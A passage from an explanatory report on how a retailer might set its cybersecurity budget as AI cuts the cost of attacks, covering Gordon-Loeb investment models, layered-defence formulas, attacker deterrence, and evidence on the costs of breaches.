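Criminals do not need the newest model, however. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of freely available hacking tools, which they used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are therefore more likely to get in through the retailer's outdated server than through an undiscovered flaw.

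### Flaws that run out

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, disputed the comparison with cryptocurrency on his blog, antirez. A computer that keeps guessing at a cryptocurrency puzzle will eventually solve it, so the side with more computing power wins. He argued that a program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths for a model to explore. After enough runs the model has tried them all, and any flaw it still misses is beyond its abilities. His example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system caused by several errors acting together. Sanfilippo found that weaker models noticed some of the errors without understanding how they combined, and he expects that no number of further runs would help them. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than spending.

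Breunig's rule holds only for flaws that are very hard for the current model to find. If a program has 20 flaws, and each run of a model has a 10% chance of finding any given one, there is a 90% chance that the defender will have found all 20 after 50 runs. An attacker who then paid for 10,000 runs would probably find nothing, despite spending 200 times as much. But if the program also has a flaw that each run has only a 0.1% chance of finding, the defender's 50 runs will probably miss it, and an attacker who pays for 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of finding it.

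If Sanfilippo is right, a defender can finish searching for vulnerabilities with today's model but must start again when a better one appears. Early access to the better model is then worth more than a larger budget. Anthropic gave selected software makers this head start when it restricted access to Mythos Preview.

Defenders can also fix a flaw once for everybody. In his 2026 post on Breunig's essay, the programmer Simon Willison points out that everyone who uses an open-source library, free code that many programs share, benefits from the money anyone spends on securing it. If 10,000 firms each put in $100, they can fund a $1 million search for flaws in the library, which few of them could afford alone. Breunig accepts this, but adds that a flaw in a popular library is also worth more to attackers, so they will spend more looking for it.

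Repairs on this scale have begun. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the project behind Linux had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a shared repair protects the retailer only after it installs the update, and installing a thousand fixes a month is a lot of work. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now, and thinks defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

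Designers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once, which saves the cost of finding them individually. The iPhone 17, for example, has memory integrity enforcement, which blocks many attacks that rely on errors in how programs use memory. As Böhme observed, attackers then move to the next easiest class, so the benefit depends on how much harder that class is to exploit. Most firms get this kind of security by choosing suppliers rather than by searching for flaws themselves.

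### Layers of defence against cheap attacks

Breunig's rule treats a system as a single wall, but a company network usually has several controls between an intruder and anything valuable. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined how such layers hold up against huge numbers of AI attackers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), he starts with n defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability p. An attack gets through only if all of them fail, which has probability pⁿ. If N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

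L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, N is approximately L ÷ pⁿ, so the number of attacks the defences can withstand at a given risk grows exponentially with the number of defences. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time leave five attackers with a combined chance of a breach of about 0.1%. By his formula, adding 17 more such defences would let the retailer face a million times as many attacks at the same risk.

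Lohn calls such increases relatively small but notes that each defence adds expense and can slow staff down. A retailer might not consider going from ten defences to 27 a small change. The defences must also fail independently. If one stolen administrator password gets an attacker past five of them, those five should count as one in the formula.

Lohn then considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. Such an attacker will eventually get through unless the defender notices the attempts first. If there are 15 defences that each take an average of 20 tries to break, and each try has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the tries each one takes or the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

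The same sensitivity can work against the defender. If a better model needs ten tries for each defence instead of twenty, a breach goes from unlikely to almost certain under Lohn's formula. Raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% would bring the chance back down to about 6%. If the defender detects nothing, the formula implies that a learning attacker always succeeds, however many layers there are. This may explain AISI's December result, since no security team was watching Zero Energy. The test measured the cost of breaking into an unwatched network, and a firm that responds quickly to alerts could be much more expensive to attack.

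Lohn describes his models as simplifications. For example, he assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, and he ignores that repairing a defence after one attack also stops others. The models are useful for comparing purchases, but nobody has measured p or the detection rate for an ordinary firm well enough to use them to calculate its chance of a breach.

### Budgeting against a price that moves

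A retailer that fixed its 2026 budget in January did so three months before any model completed The Last Ones. By November a model could break into a stronger network for $168, while its immediate predecessor had needed two and a half times as much. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A yearly budget meant to keep attacks above a fixed price can go out of date within a few months, at a time nobody can predict.

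The inequality also becomes less useful as attempts get cheaper. With a gain of $100,000, an attempt that costs $12,500 pays only if it works more than 12.5% of the time, while one that costs $168 needs to work only more than 0.17% of the time, leaving aside the gang's other expenses. Defenders can't do much about the price of tokens, but they can make success less likely through updates and detection, and reduce what a thief would gain. If the retailer deletes old card numbers, the gang gets less money whichever model it uses.

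For these reasons, the price of an attack is a poor basis for the whole budget, but it is worth measuring. The board learns very little from a quiet year, whereas a test on a copy of the network produces a result every time. If testers with the best available model get in for $500 in March and cannot get in for $50,000 in June, the changes made in between have probably helped. The tests may also give some warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models lagged the best ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the latest jumps in ability, but what the best model can do to the retailer's network today is still a reasonable guess at what an ordinary gang could do within a year.

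The board could therefore fix the class of attacker it wants to withstand for the year, and the amount of card data it is willing to hold. It could keep part of the money in reserve for new tests and repairs whenever a much stronger model appears. The board would use the attack price to decide when to spend the reserve, but could not use it to set the size of the budget, because two firms that cost the same to attack may have very different amounts to lose.

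## The formula for how much to spend

The standard economic model of security spending starts from what the defender would lose. It comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* by Gordon and Loeb (2002), two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. They asked how much a firm should add to its existing protection if each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss.

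### Net benefit

The model covers one period, here a year, and one set of information, such as the retailer's card data. It uses four quantities:

- λ is the cost of a breach.
- t is the chance that somebody attacks.
- v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the firm's existing protection. Gordon and Loeb call this the vulnerability, a word NIST uses for a weakness rather than a probability.
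- z is the new money the firm spends on security.

The firm can't change t or λ in this model, so Gordon and Loeb multiply them to get the potential loss, L = tλ. Criminals probe every online shop constantly, so the retailer can take t as 1. Its L is then the full $10 million and its v is 20% a year.

S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. If the firm spends nothing, S equals v. Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls towards zero as z grows, but more and more slowly, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

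Without new spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z, v) × L, so the net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending as long as the next dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when it cuts the loss by exactly a dollar. The best amount z* therefore satisfies −S′(z*, v) × L = 1, where S′, the slope of S, is the change in the breach chance per extra dollar.

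### The retailer's best budget

To get a figure from this condition, somebody has to specify S. Gordon and Loeb used two families of curves, which they called class I and class II. The first is a power curve:

S = v ÷ (az + 1)^b

Here a and b measure how much protection a dollar buys. If b is 1 and a is 0.000005 per dollar, the retailer's first $200,000 cuts its yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%, but the second $200,000 cuts it only to 6.7%.

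With b = 1, the condition for the best budget becomes (az + 1)² = avL, which gives

z* = (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a

For the retailer, avL is 0.000005 × 0.2 × $10 million, or 10. Its square root is about 3.16, so z* is (3.16 − 1) ÷ 0.000005, or about $432,000.

| New spending | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
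| $200,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $432,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 | $1,065,000 |
| $600,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 3.3% | $333,000 | $1,333,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 1.8% | $182,000 | $2,182,000 |

At the best budget the retailer still has a 6.3% chance of a $10 million breach each year, or about one every 16 years. Halving that chance would take another $632,000 a year and reduce the expected loss by only $316,000. The formula thus sets both the budget and the risk the retailer accepts. If the board had set a risk budget of 10% beforehand, the retailer would have stopped at $200,000 and missed a further $232,000 of spending that would have cut the expected loss by $368,000.

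Any budget between about $220,000 and $750,000 keeps the total in the last column within 10% of its minimum, so a small error in the budget matters little. An error in the estimate of the potential loss, L, matters more. If L is $1 million, avL is 1 and the best new spending is zero. If L is $100 million, the best spending is $1.8 million, which leaves a 2% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $2 million. A firm may not be able to tell which of these losses it faces.

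As a rises, the retailer's best budget first grows and then shrinks. It is largest, at $500,000, when a is 0.000002. If security works much better than that, with a at 0.00002, the best budget is only $266,000. If security works much worse, with a at 0.0000005, the first dollar saves no more than it costs and the retailer should spend nothing new. A small budget can therefore mean either that a little spending protects well or that spending hardly helps.

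### Where the 37% comes from

Dividing z* by the expected loss vL gives the share of that loss worth spending. For the power curve with b = 1, this share depends only on avL and peaks at 25% when avL is 4. The retailer's avL is 10, so its optimal spending of $432,000 is about 22% of its $2 million expected loss.

For other values of b, the highest possible share is

(b ÷ (b + 1))^(b + 1)

That comes to about 30% when b is 2 and 35% when b is 10. As b grows without limit, the share approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, where e is about 2.718.

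Gordon and Loeb's other family of curves is exponential, S = v^(az + 1). Each equal sum spent cuts the chance of a breach by the same proportion. If the retailer's first $200,000 halves the chance, each further $200,000 halves it again. Its best budget is then about $559,000, which leaves a 2.9% chance of a breach. The most any firm with an exponential curve should spend is again 1/e of its expected loss.

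According to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge later proved independently that the ceiling holds for a much wider range of curves. The curve has to be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining breach chance by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

To derive the 1/e limit, let h be the proportion by which the last worthwhile dollar cuts the chance of a breach. That dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the remaining expected loss must be 1/h. Every earlier dollar cut the chance by at least the same proportion, so the original expected loss was at least e^(hz*) ÷ h. The share of that original loss worth spending is therefore at most hz* × e^(−hz*), which can't exceed 1/e, its value when hz* is 1.

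The rule limits new spending, on top of whatever already keeps the retailer's breach chance at 20%, rather than the whole security budget. The percentage applies to the expected loss of $2 million, not the potential loss of $10 million, so the retailer's ceiling is about $736,000. Most firms under these curves should spend well below their ceiling.

Under the exponential curve, spending on very exposed information achieves little, because raising v to a higher power barely changes it when v is close to 1. With a at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, Gordon and Loeb find that a firm should spend nothing new if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Their example of very exposed information is the news that a firm is trying to sell a division, which so many people know about that even mild secrecy may be too expensive. They conclude that managers should normally concentrate on moderately vulnerable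 information. This advice depends on which curve is right, because under the power curve the best budget keeps rising with v.

### Curves that break the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e was a limit for every curve that met their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it was not. He argued that some threats can be removed completely by spending enough, and proposed the curve

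S = v × (1 − z/c)^k

where c is the cost of removing the threat altogether. The largest share of the expected loss worth spending is then ((k − 1) ÷ k)^(k − 1). If k is just above 2, this is nearly 50%. Because S reaches zero on this curve, it breaks one of the original assumptions, but Willemson pointed out that one can redraw its far end to meet them all without changing the best budget. If k is just above 1, the share approaches 100%. That case requires dropping only the technical condition that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which he considered unnecessary.

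When k is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, and each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. Suppose the retailer could remove its whole $2 million expected loss by handing all its card data to a specialist firm for $1.9 million a year. The purchase would be worthwhile even though it costs 95% of the expected loss. Half of the project might remove only half of the risk, so the retailer would have no reason to stop partway. The curve is not log-convex, because the last dollars remove a much larger proportion of the remaining risk than the first ones.

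Indivisible purchases can also push the best level of spending above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, and they say that their result depends on this. Suppose the only product available to the retailer costs $900,000 and cuts its chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. The product reduces the expected loss by $1.5 million, so the retailer should buy it, although the price is 45% of the original expected loss. Ebel and Mitra report that Kjell Hausken also found cases above 1/e when he studied defences whose returns rise before they fall.

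Little is known about which curve describes real firms. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson examined a study by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura that favoured the exponential curve, based on viruses spread by email. Tanaka and Matsuura had compared it only with the power curve, so another curve might have fitted better. They had also compared only the ratio of breach chances at two levels of spending, and several different curves can produce the same ratio. The 37% ceiling has been proved only for certain curves, so it is a rule of thumb for a firm that has not measured its own.

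### Attackers who respond to the budget

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker attacks with a fixed probability, whatever the firm spends. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender spends first, and the attacker then sees the chance s that a single attempt will work and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds. With y attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^y.

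An attacker who cares only about money makes no attempts when s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). When an attempt costs little compared with the gain, this threshold is almost the same as the break-even point, c ÷ G. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the price of deterrence.

Suppose, as before, that a gang could gain $100,000 from the retailer's card data and that each attempt costs $5,000. Suppose also that the retailer's 20% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rather than the chance of a breach in a year. The gang gives up once s falls to 4.9%, which costs the retailer about $620,000 on the power curve used earlier. If the retailer stops at $432,000, each attempt has a 6.3% chance of success. The gang then does best by making about four attempts, with a 23% chance of getting in. The retailer's expected loss would be about $2.3 million, so it should spend the extra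 $188,000 to drive the gang away.

Ebel and Mitra find that a defender's best choice is always to spend enough to deter the attacker, spend nothing, or spend some amount in between. A small change in v can change which of these is best. In general, the best amount is well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. It can approach the whole potential loss L, because a persistent attacker can make a breach almost certain.

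The model gives a strange result when attempts are very cheap. If an attempt on the retailer cost $168, like the AI break-ins on the Zero Energy network, the retailer would have to spend about $23.6 million to deter the gang, more than twice what a breach would cost. The retailer's best budget would be zero, because the gang would get in if the retailer spent anything less than $23.6 million.

That result holds only if nobody responds to the failed attempts. The calculation also changes if the retailer deletes most of its card numbers. If the remaining numbers were worth only $2,000 to the gang, deterrence would cost about $296,000, even at $168 an attempt.

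### Spending that makes attacks less likely

Deterrence doesn't have to be all or nothing. Matsuura (2009), in *Productivity Space of Information Security in an Extension of the Gordon-Loeb's Investment Model*, kept Gordon and Loeb's single decision-maker but let spending reduce the chance of an attack as well as the chance that it succeeds. The same money z reduces v to S(z, v) and t to T(z, t), so the net benefit becomes

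λ × [vt − S(z, v) × T(z, t)] − z

Matsuura used exponential curves for both S and T. Kanai and Matsuura (2026) give firewalls and limits on repeated requests as examples of measures that may lead attackers to give up. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, their paper, extends the model to a Japanese scheme in which a published security rating may also deter attackers.

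Suppose the retailer faces a 50% chance of a serious attack, which has a 40% chance of succeeding. The breach chance is still 20% and the expected loss still $2 million. If each $200,000 spent halves the chance that an attack succeeds but doesn't change the chance of an attack, the best budget is the same $559,000 as before. The best budget can be smaller when the same spending also makes an attack less likely. If each $400,000 of it halves the chance of an attack, the best budget falls to about $450,000, and the remaining breach chance falls from 2.9% to 1.9%.

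Matsuura divides firms into three groups by what their security spending can achieve. A firm whose spending does little to reduce either the chance of an attack or the chance that it succeeds should not invest. A firm that can block attacks but can't discourage them should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, as Gordon and Loeb advised. A firm that is good at discouraging attacks should concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because it can protect even a weak system by making attacks on it rare.

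### Budgets that change during the year

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm decides once how much to spend, but attacks often come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a new flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model these bursts with a Hawkes process, in which each attack raises the rate of further attacks by an amount that fades over time. In one simulation, the background rate is 27 attacks per period, but the long-run average is 67.5 because attacks set off more attacks.

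In Callegaro and colleagues' model, a firm can change its rate of spending after every attack, and its defences lose value as technology ages. In their numerical results, a firm that adjusts its spending this way does significantly better than one that fixes its budget in advance or one that plans for attacks arriving independently at a steady rate. This supports keeping some money in reserve. The estimated gain is optimistic, though, because a real firm can't hire staff or install software the moment an attack arrives, and they assume that attackers do not react to the firm's spending.

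The one-year model may also overstate what security costs. A firewall bought this year will still provide some protection next year, but the model in effect charges its full cost to this year. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) spreads the cost over the life of the equipment and also requires the investment to earn a return. On balance, it finds that security costs less to use than the original model implies.

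### The formula as a practical guide

Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou have argued that managers can use the model without doing the calculus. Their guide, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), has four steps. The firm estimates what a breach of each set of information would cost, and then how likely one is. It arranges the sets in a grid by expected loss, and spends more on protecting each one until the next increment would save less than it costs.

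In the guide's invented example, a maker of household appliances has 20 sets of information, each worth $20 million to $100 million and with a 20% to 80% chance of being breached. The firm spends in units of $1 million, and under the guide's assumptions a unit usually achieves more where the chance of a breach is higher. A $100 million set with a 60% chance receives $4 million. Another $100 million set has an 80% chance and a larger expected loss, but it receives only $3 million, because the first three units reduce its risk so much that a fourth would save less than it costs. Across all 20 sets, the firm spends about $55 million, or 9% of the combined expected loss of $600 million.

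The guide acknowledges Willemson's and Hausken's exceptions to the 37% rule. Its method of buying one unit at a time does not depend on the rule, but it can go wrong when a defence works only once it is complete. The first unit might then save less than it costs, and the firm would stop before buying the later units that make the whole purchase worthwhile.

In September 2026 the three researchers restated their argument in light of AI-assisted attacks, in a paper summarised in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They recommend 37% of the expected loss as a general upper limit. They accept that the model is static but argue that a firm can update the attack probability, the potential loss and the effectiveness of its spending as conditions change. They also want firms to count losses to customers and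 business partners, which increases the amount a firm should spend.

Suppose that better attack tools double the retailer's breach chance to 40% and halve what each dollar of defence achieves. On the power curve, the best budget doubles to about $865,000, and the remaining breach chance also doubles, to 12.6%. If the board updated its spending but left its risk budget at 6.3%, the remaining breach chance would be twice that risk budget. Updating the inputs also doesn't show whether the power curve is the right one for the retailer.

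The formula also assumes a firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average results. Such a firm sees no difference between a certain loss of $632,000 a year and a 6.3% chance of losing $10 million. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses for this reason and noted that a risk-averse firm should spend more. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando (2024) argue that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision, and add measures based on the worst loss a firm should expect at a chosen confidence level.

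If the retailer could not survive a $10 million loss, its board might want to be 95% sure of getting through the year without one. That would take $600,000, which is about $168,000 more than the formula's answer. The extra spending would reduce the expected loss by about $132,000, so the added safety would have a net cost of about $35,000 a year.

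## Whether losses and probabilities can be estimated

The formula for the best budget assumes that the probability and cost of a breach are known, but the retailer has to estimate both. On the power curve, underestimating the cost tenfold would make any new spending look like a waste.

### Annualised loss expectancy

The traditional method gives each risk a single figure for expected yearly loss, the annualised loss expectancy. This is the cost of one incident (the single loss expectancy) multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year (the annual rate of occurrence).

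Organisations can estimate losses and probabilities well when the losses are frequent. The bank in Anderson's example can take both figures for teller theft from its own books. It has no such records for the rare SWIFT fraud, so somebody has to guess, and the guess looks as precise as the teller theft figures in the same column.

### Ranges and simulated years

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, replaces each single figure with a range. Jack Jones, who created the method, writes in *Attacking FAIR* that for many years it was practically the only model for quantifying cyber risk. FAIR splits risk into how often losses happen and how much each one costs. The frequency depends on how often someone attempts an attack and how often attempts succeed. The cost includes the firm's own repairs and the consequences of other people's reactions, such as lawsuits.

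The analyst gives each factor a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. People are called calibrated if they have practised until their ranges are right about that often. FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?* recommends hard data where they exist and calibrated estimates where they do not. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year.

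The retailer's analysts could start from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) instead of the invented figures. The study draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents and estimates that a typical retailer has a 7.3% chance of a significant incident each year. Across all industries, the median reported loss between 2015 and 2024 was $603,000, and one loss in 20 exceeded $32 million.

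The analysts let the yearly chance vary evenly between 5% and 10%. They also assume that losses are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve, so that enormous losses are rare but possible. Nine losses in ten then fall between about $11,000 and $32 million. In one simulated year the computer might pick a chance of 6.2%, find that no incident occurs, and record a loss of zero. In another it might pick 8.8%, find that an incident does occur, and draw a loss of $240,000. Ten thousand such years should come out roughly like this:

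| Loss in the year | Years out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,250 |
| More than $1 million | 310 |
| More than $10 million | 90 |
| More than $100 million | 13 |

The average loss is about $830,000 a year, although the retailer loses less than that in about 97% of the years. About three-fifths of the average comes from the 13 years with losses above $100 million. If the analysts decide that a firm of this size could not lose more than $100 million, the average falls to about $450,000. They could not determine from the retailer's own experience which figure is right.

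### What breaches have cost firms

The retailer could find several other figures for the cost of a breach. IBM (2026), which sells security services, reports an average of $4.99 million among 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Cyentia Institute's average is $14 million, more than 20 times its median. Its median for retailers fell from $6.5 million in 2008 to $142,000 in 2024, while its median for all industries rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million.

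IBM and the Cyentia Institute measure losses differently. IBM's figures come from the Ponemon Institute, which surveys breached organisations and has left out breaches of more than 100,000 records. Cyentia counts losses that appear in public records, mostly direct ones such as the cost of responding, so it may miss the cost of losing customers.

Public records also omit most costs. *The True Cost of a Data Breach* (Jorion and Freund, 2023) examined 62,306 cases of lost data in an earlier version of the database that the Cyentia Institute uses. Of the cases where the number of lost records was known, only 1.8% had a recorded cost. Costs that appear in court papers or company filings are probably larger than usual, which would make the median loss in such data too high.

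Some firms estimate the cost of a breach by multiplying the number of records they hold by a fixed price. Jorion and Freund found that a price of $180 a record explained only 8% of the variation in costs. Their best model, which added lawsuits, the type of data and the number of employees, explained 42% for breaches from 2019 onwards.

NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7% of insurance claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% for larger firms. In the simulation, 19% of incidents passed $5 million. Insurers see many small incidents that never become public, so an analyst who used their loss figures would also have to assume more incidents a year. A small retailer that used the all-industry losses would probably still overstate its chance of a very large loss.

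All of these figures describe the past. The Cyentia Institute's data end in 2024, before any AI model could break into a simulated company network unaided. IBM attributes one in four malicious breaches in its latest sample to attacks that used AI, and puts the average cost of these breaches at $6 million.

### Losses in company accounts

A company's accounts should reflect even the costs it never announces. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) linked 338 incidents to the quarterly filings of US public companies for 2014 to 2025. They paired each victim with a company in the same industry that had similar size and profits but no incident. They compared the two from four quarters before the incident became public to four quarters after, and attributed any gap that opened between them to the incident. The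 main figures for the two groups had moved together before the incidents, which supports that attribution.

Two quarters after an incident, the average victim's overheads were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. For a company with quarterly overheads of $500 million, that is an extra $35 million in one quarter. The average victim's liabilities were also about 7% higher, and its profits fell later in the year.

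The effects differed by type of attack, which the average does not show. After data breaches, companies' liabilities were about 13% higher by the third quarter, and they spent more on equipment and research, but their operating profit did not fall noticeably. After ransomware attacks, companies did not borrow noticeably more, but their operating profit fell in the third and fourth quarters. By the fourth quarter, customers owed them about 15% less, probably because they had sold and billed less.

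Mutallimov and colleagues interpret the spending after data breaches as repair work. But inventories and customers' unpaid bills also rose, as they do at any growing company, so some of the victims may have been expanding. The similar trends before the breaches make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

The method cannot estimate the lost profit in dollars. Because profits can be negative, the researchers had to rescale them in a way that shows the direction of a change much better than its size. Some victims also stopped filing balance-sheet figures after the attack. The median victim had assets of $5.8 billion, so the results may not apply to a small retailer.

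### Why stock-price studies conflict

Most earlier research used share prices instead. An event study estimates how a company's share price would normally have moved in the days around the announcement of a breach, and attributes any difference to the breach. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, this measures the cost investors expect, not the actual cost, and it leaves out unannounced breaches.

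Measures of the loss from a single breach can differ widely. In 2013 hackers took the personal information of almost 70 million customers of the retailer Target. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Target's shares lost $890 million in value on the day of the announcement. Its earnings before interest and tax were $1.59 billion lower over the next four quarters than over the previous four, though the breach may not have caused the whole fall. Target itself reported breach-related expenses of $292 million.

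Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.76% over three days in attacks from 2005 to 2014. The fall was statistically significant only when the attackers took personal financial information. Studies will therefore get different averages if they include different proportions of each type of attack.

Estimates of how far share prices fall after an incident also depend on the statistical method. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found an average fall of 0.89% for incidents from 2012 to 2022. This was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for share prices being more volatile around such news and for the shares of similar companies moving together, which makes the incidents less independent as evidence. Data breaches alone still showed a fall of 1.3%, while ransomware had no detectable effect.

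Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 disclosures under a US rule adopted in 2023 and found that share prices had fallen by an average of 3.07% by the fifth trading day. Shares in small companies fell by 7.49%, while those in larger ones rose by 0.43%. He did not subtract the movement of the whole market, so a general fall in small companies' shares that week would look like an effect of breaches.

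Share prices seem to react to stolen data but not to ransomware, while company accounts show ransomware doing more harm to profits. Both could be right, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit. A ransomware attack may reduce profits for only two or three quarters, whereas lawsuits over stolen data can last for years.

### When the average has no stable value

A heavy-tailed loss is one where a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

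P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If m is the smallest loss and α is above 1, the mean loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1) and the median is m × 2^(1/α). When α is 1.2, the mean is 6 times the smallest loss and the median is about 1.8 times.

If the smallest loss were $100,000, the average breach would cost $600,000 and the median breach $178,000. About 88% of breaches would cost less than the average, and the costliest 1% would account for 46% of all losses. Halving the error in the estimated average would take 64 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for data without such extreme losses.

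When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of a sample keeps growing as more breaches are added, and there is no finite expected loss to put into Gordon and Loeb's formula. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its average loss is finite but depends on that limit. If α is 0.7 and the smallest loss is again $100,000, the average is $1.1 million for a firm that can lose at most $10 million, and $5 million for one that can lose $1 billion. Losses beyond the limit fall on customers and others.

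Researchers disagree about whether real breaches are like this. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1 from 956 events, which implies an infinite mean. But they counted stolen identities, not dollars, and their fit applies only to thefts of more than about 70,000 identities. They also found that the largest thefts grow with the size of the organisation, so the very heavy tail comes partly from mixing small organisations with huge ones. Thieves can steal only so many identities from any one organisation, and the retailer can lower its own limit by holding fewer customers' details.

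Converting identities into dollars can change whether the mean loss is finite. In an older formula quoted by Jorion and Freund, cost rises with the 0.76 power of the number of records. Dividing the tail exponent for identities, 0.7, by 0.76 gives a tail exponent for dollars of about 0.92, which still means an infinite mean. In their own model for recent breaches, the power is about 0.31, which gives an exponent of about 2.3 and a finite mean.

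Studies of financial losses also disagree about whether the mean loss is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most kinds had an infinite mean, whatever the industry. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used complaints to the French police and found a finite mean. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes research that fitted lognormal distributions, which always have a finite mean, to breach sizes. Police complaints and public loss records cover different victims, and each estimate of the tail depends on a few extreme cases, so more than one of these results may be right for its own data.

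An organisation may also be able to make extreme incidents less likely. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analysed 60,767 incidents at one large organisation over more than six years. A few took orders of magnitude more effort to resolve than the rest, but the distribution of effort became less skewed over time.

### The case for giving up on estimates

Donn Parker, a veteran security researcher, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2007 that nobody can measure security risk, except for frequent losses such as virus attacks, where a firm can calculate the return on its spending from experience. The frequency and impact of rare attacks by fraudsters, spies and saboteurs depend on enemies whose identities, skills and motives are unknown. Blocking one route may send those enemies to another, so reducing one risk can increase a different one. Victims keep their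 losses secret, and Parker knew of no published evidence that risk assessments worked.

He also thought that risk calculations make it too easy for managers to accept weaknesses in exchange for other benefits. He wanted firms to rely on diligence instead, which meant doing better than comparable firms, exceeding what standards and laws require, and using both well-known good controls and stronger new ones.

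Diligence gives the retailer's CISO a list of things to do and a defence against a charge of negligence, but it does not show how far beyond other firms to go or which item to drop when money runs out. If other firms chose their controls by guesswork, a CISO who copied them would be relying on guesswork too.

Adam Shostack, an expert on threat modelling (the systematic search for what could go wrong with a system), argues in *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails* (2025) that most teams should put less effort into risk management or stop doing it. For example, companies waste effort by each working out an acceptable failure rate for phishing tests, in which staff receive fake scam emails. If their answers follow a bell curve around the right one, almost half will be too lax. He would prefer a standard rate. That makes sense where firms are alike, but a hospital and a florist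 may have good reasons to choose different rates.

SC World's *OWASP Global AppSec* reports that at a conference in November 2025, Shostack asked who in the audience had used risk to quantify a security issue. Many people raised their hands, but far fewer did when he asked who had had the data they needed. As an alternative, he pointed to the "bug bars" at Microsoft, his former employer, which rank flaws by severity and ignore likelihood. He also recommended considering what a fix costs and what it achieves.

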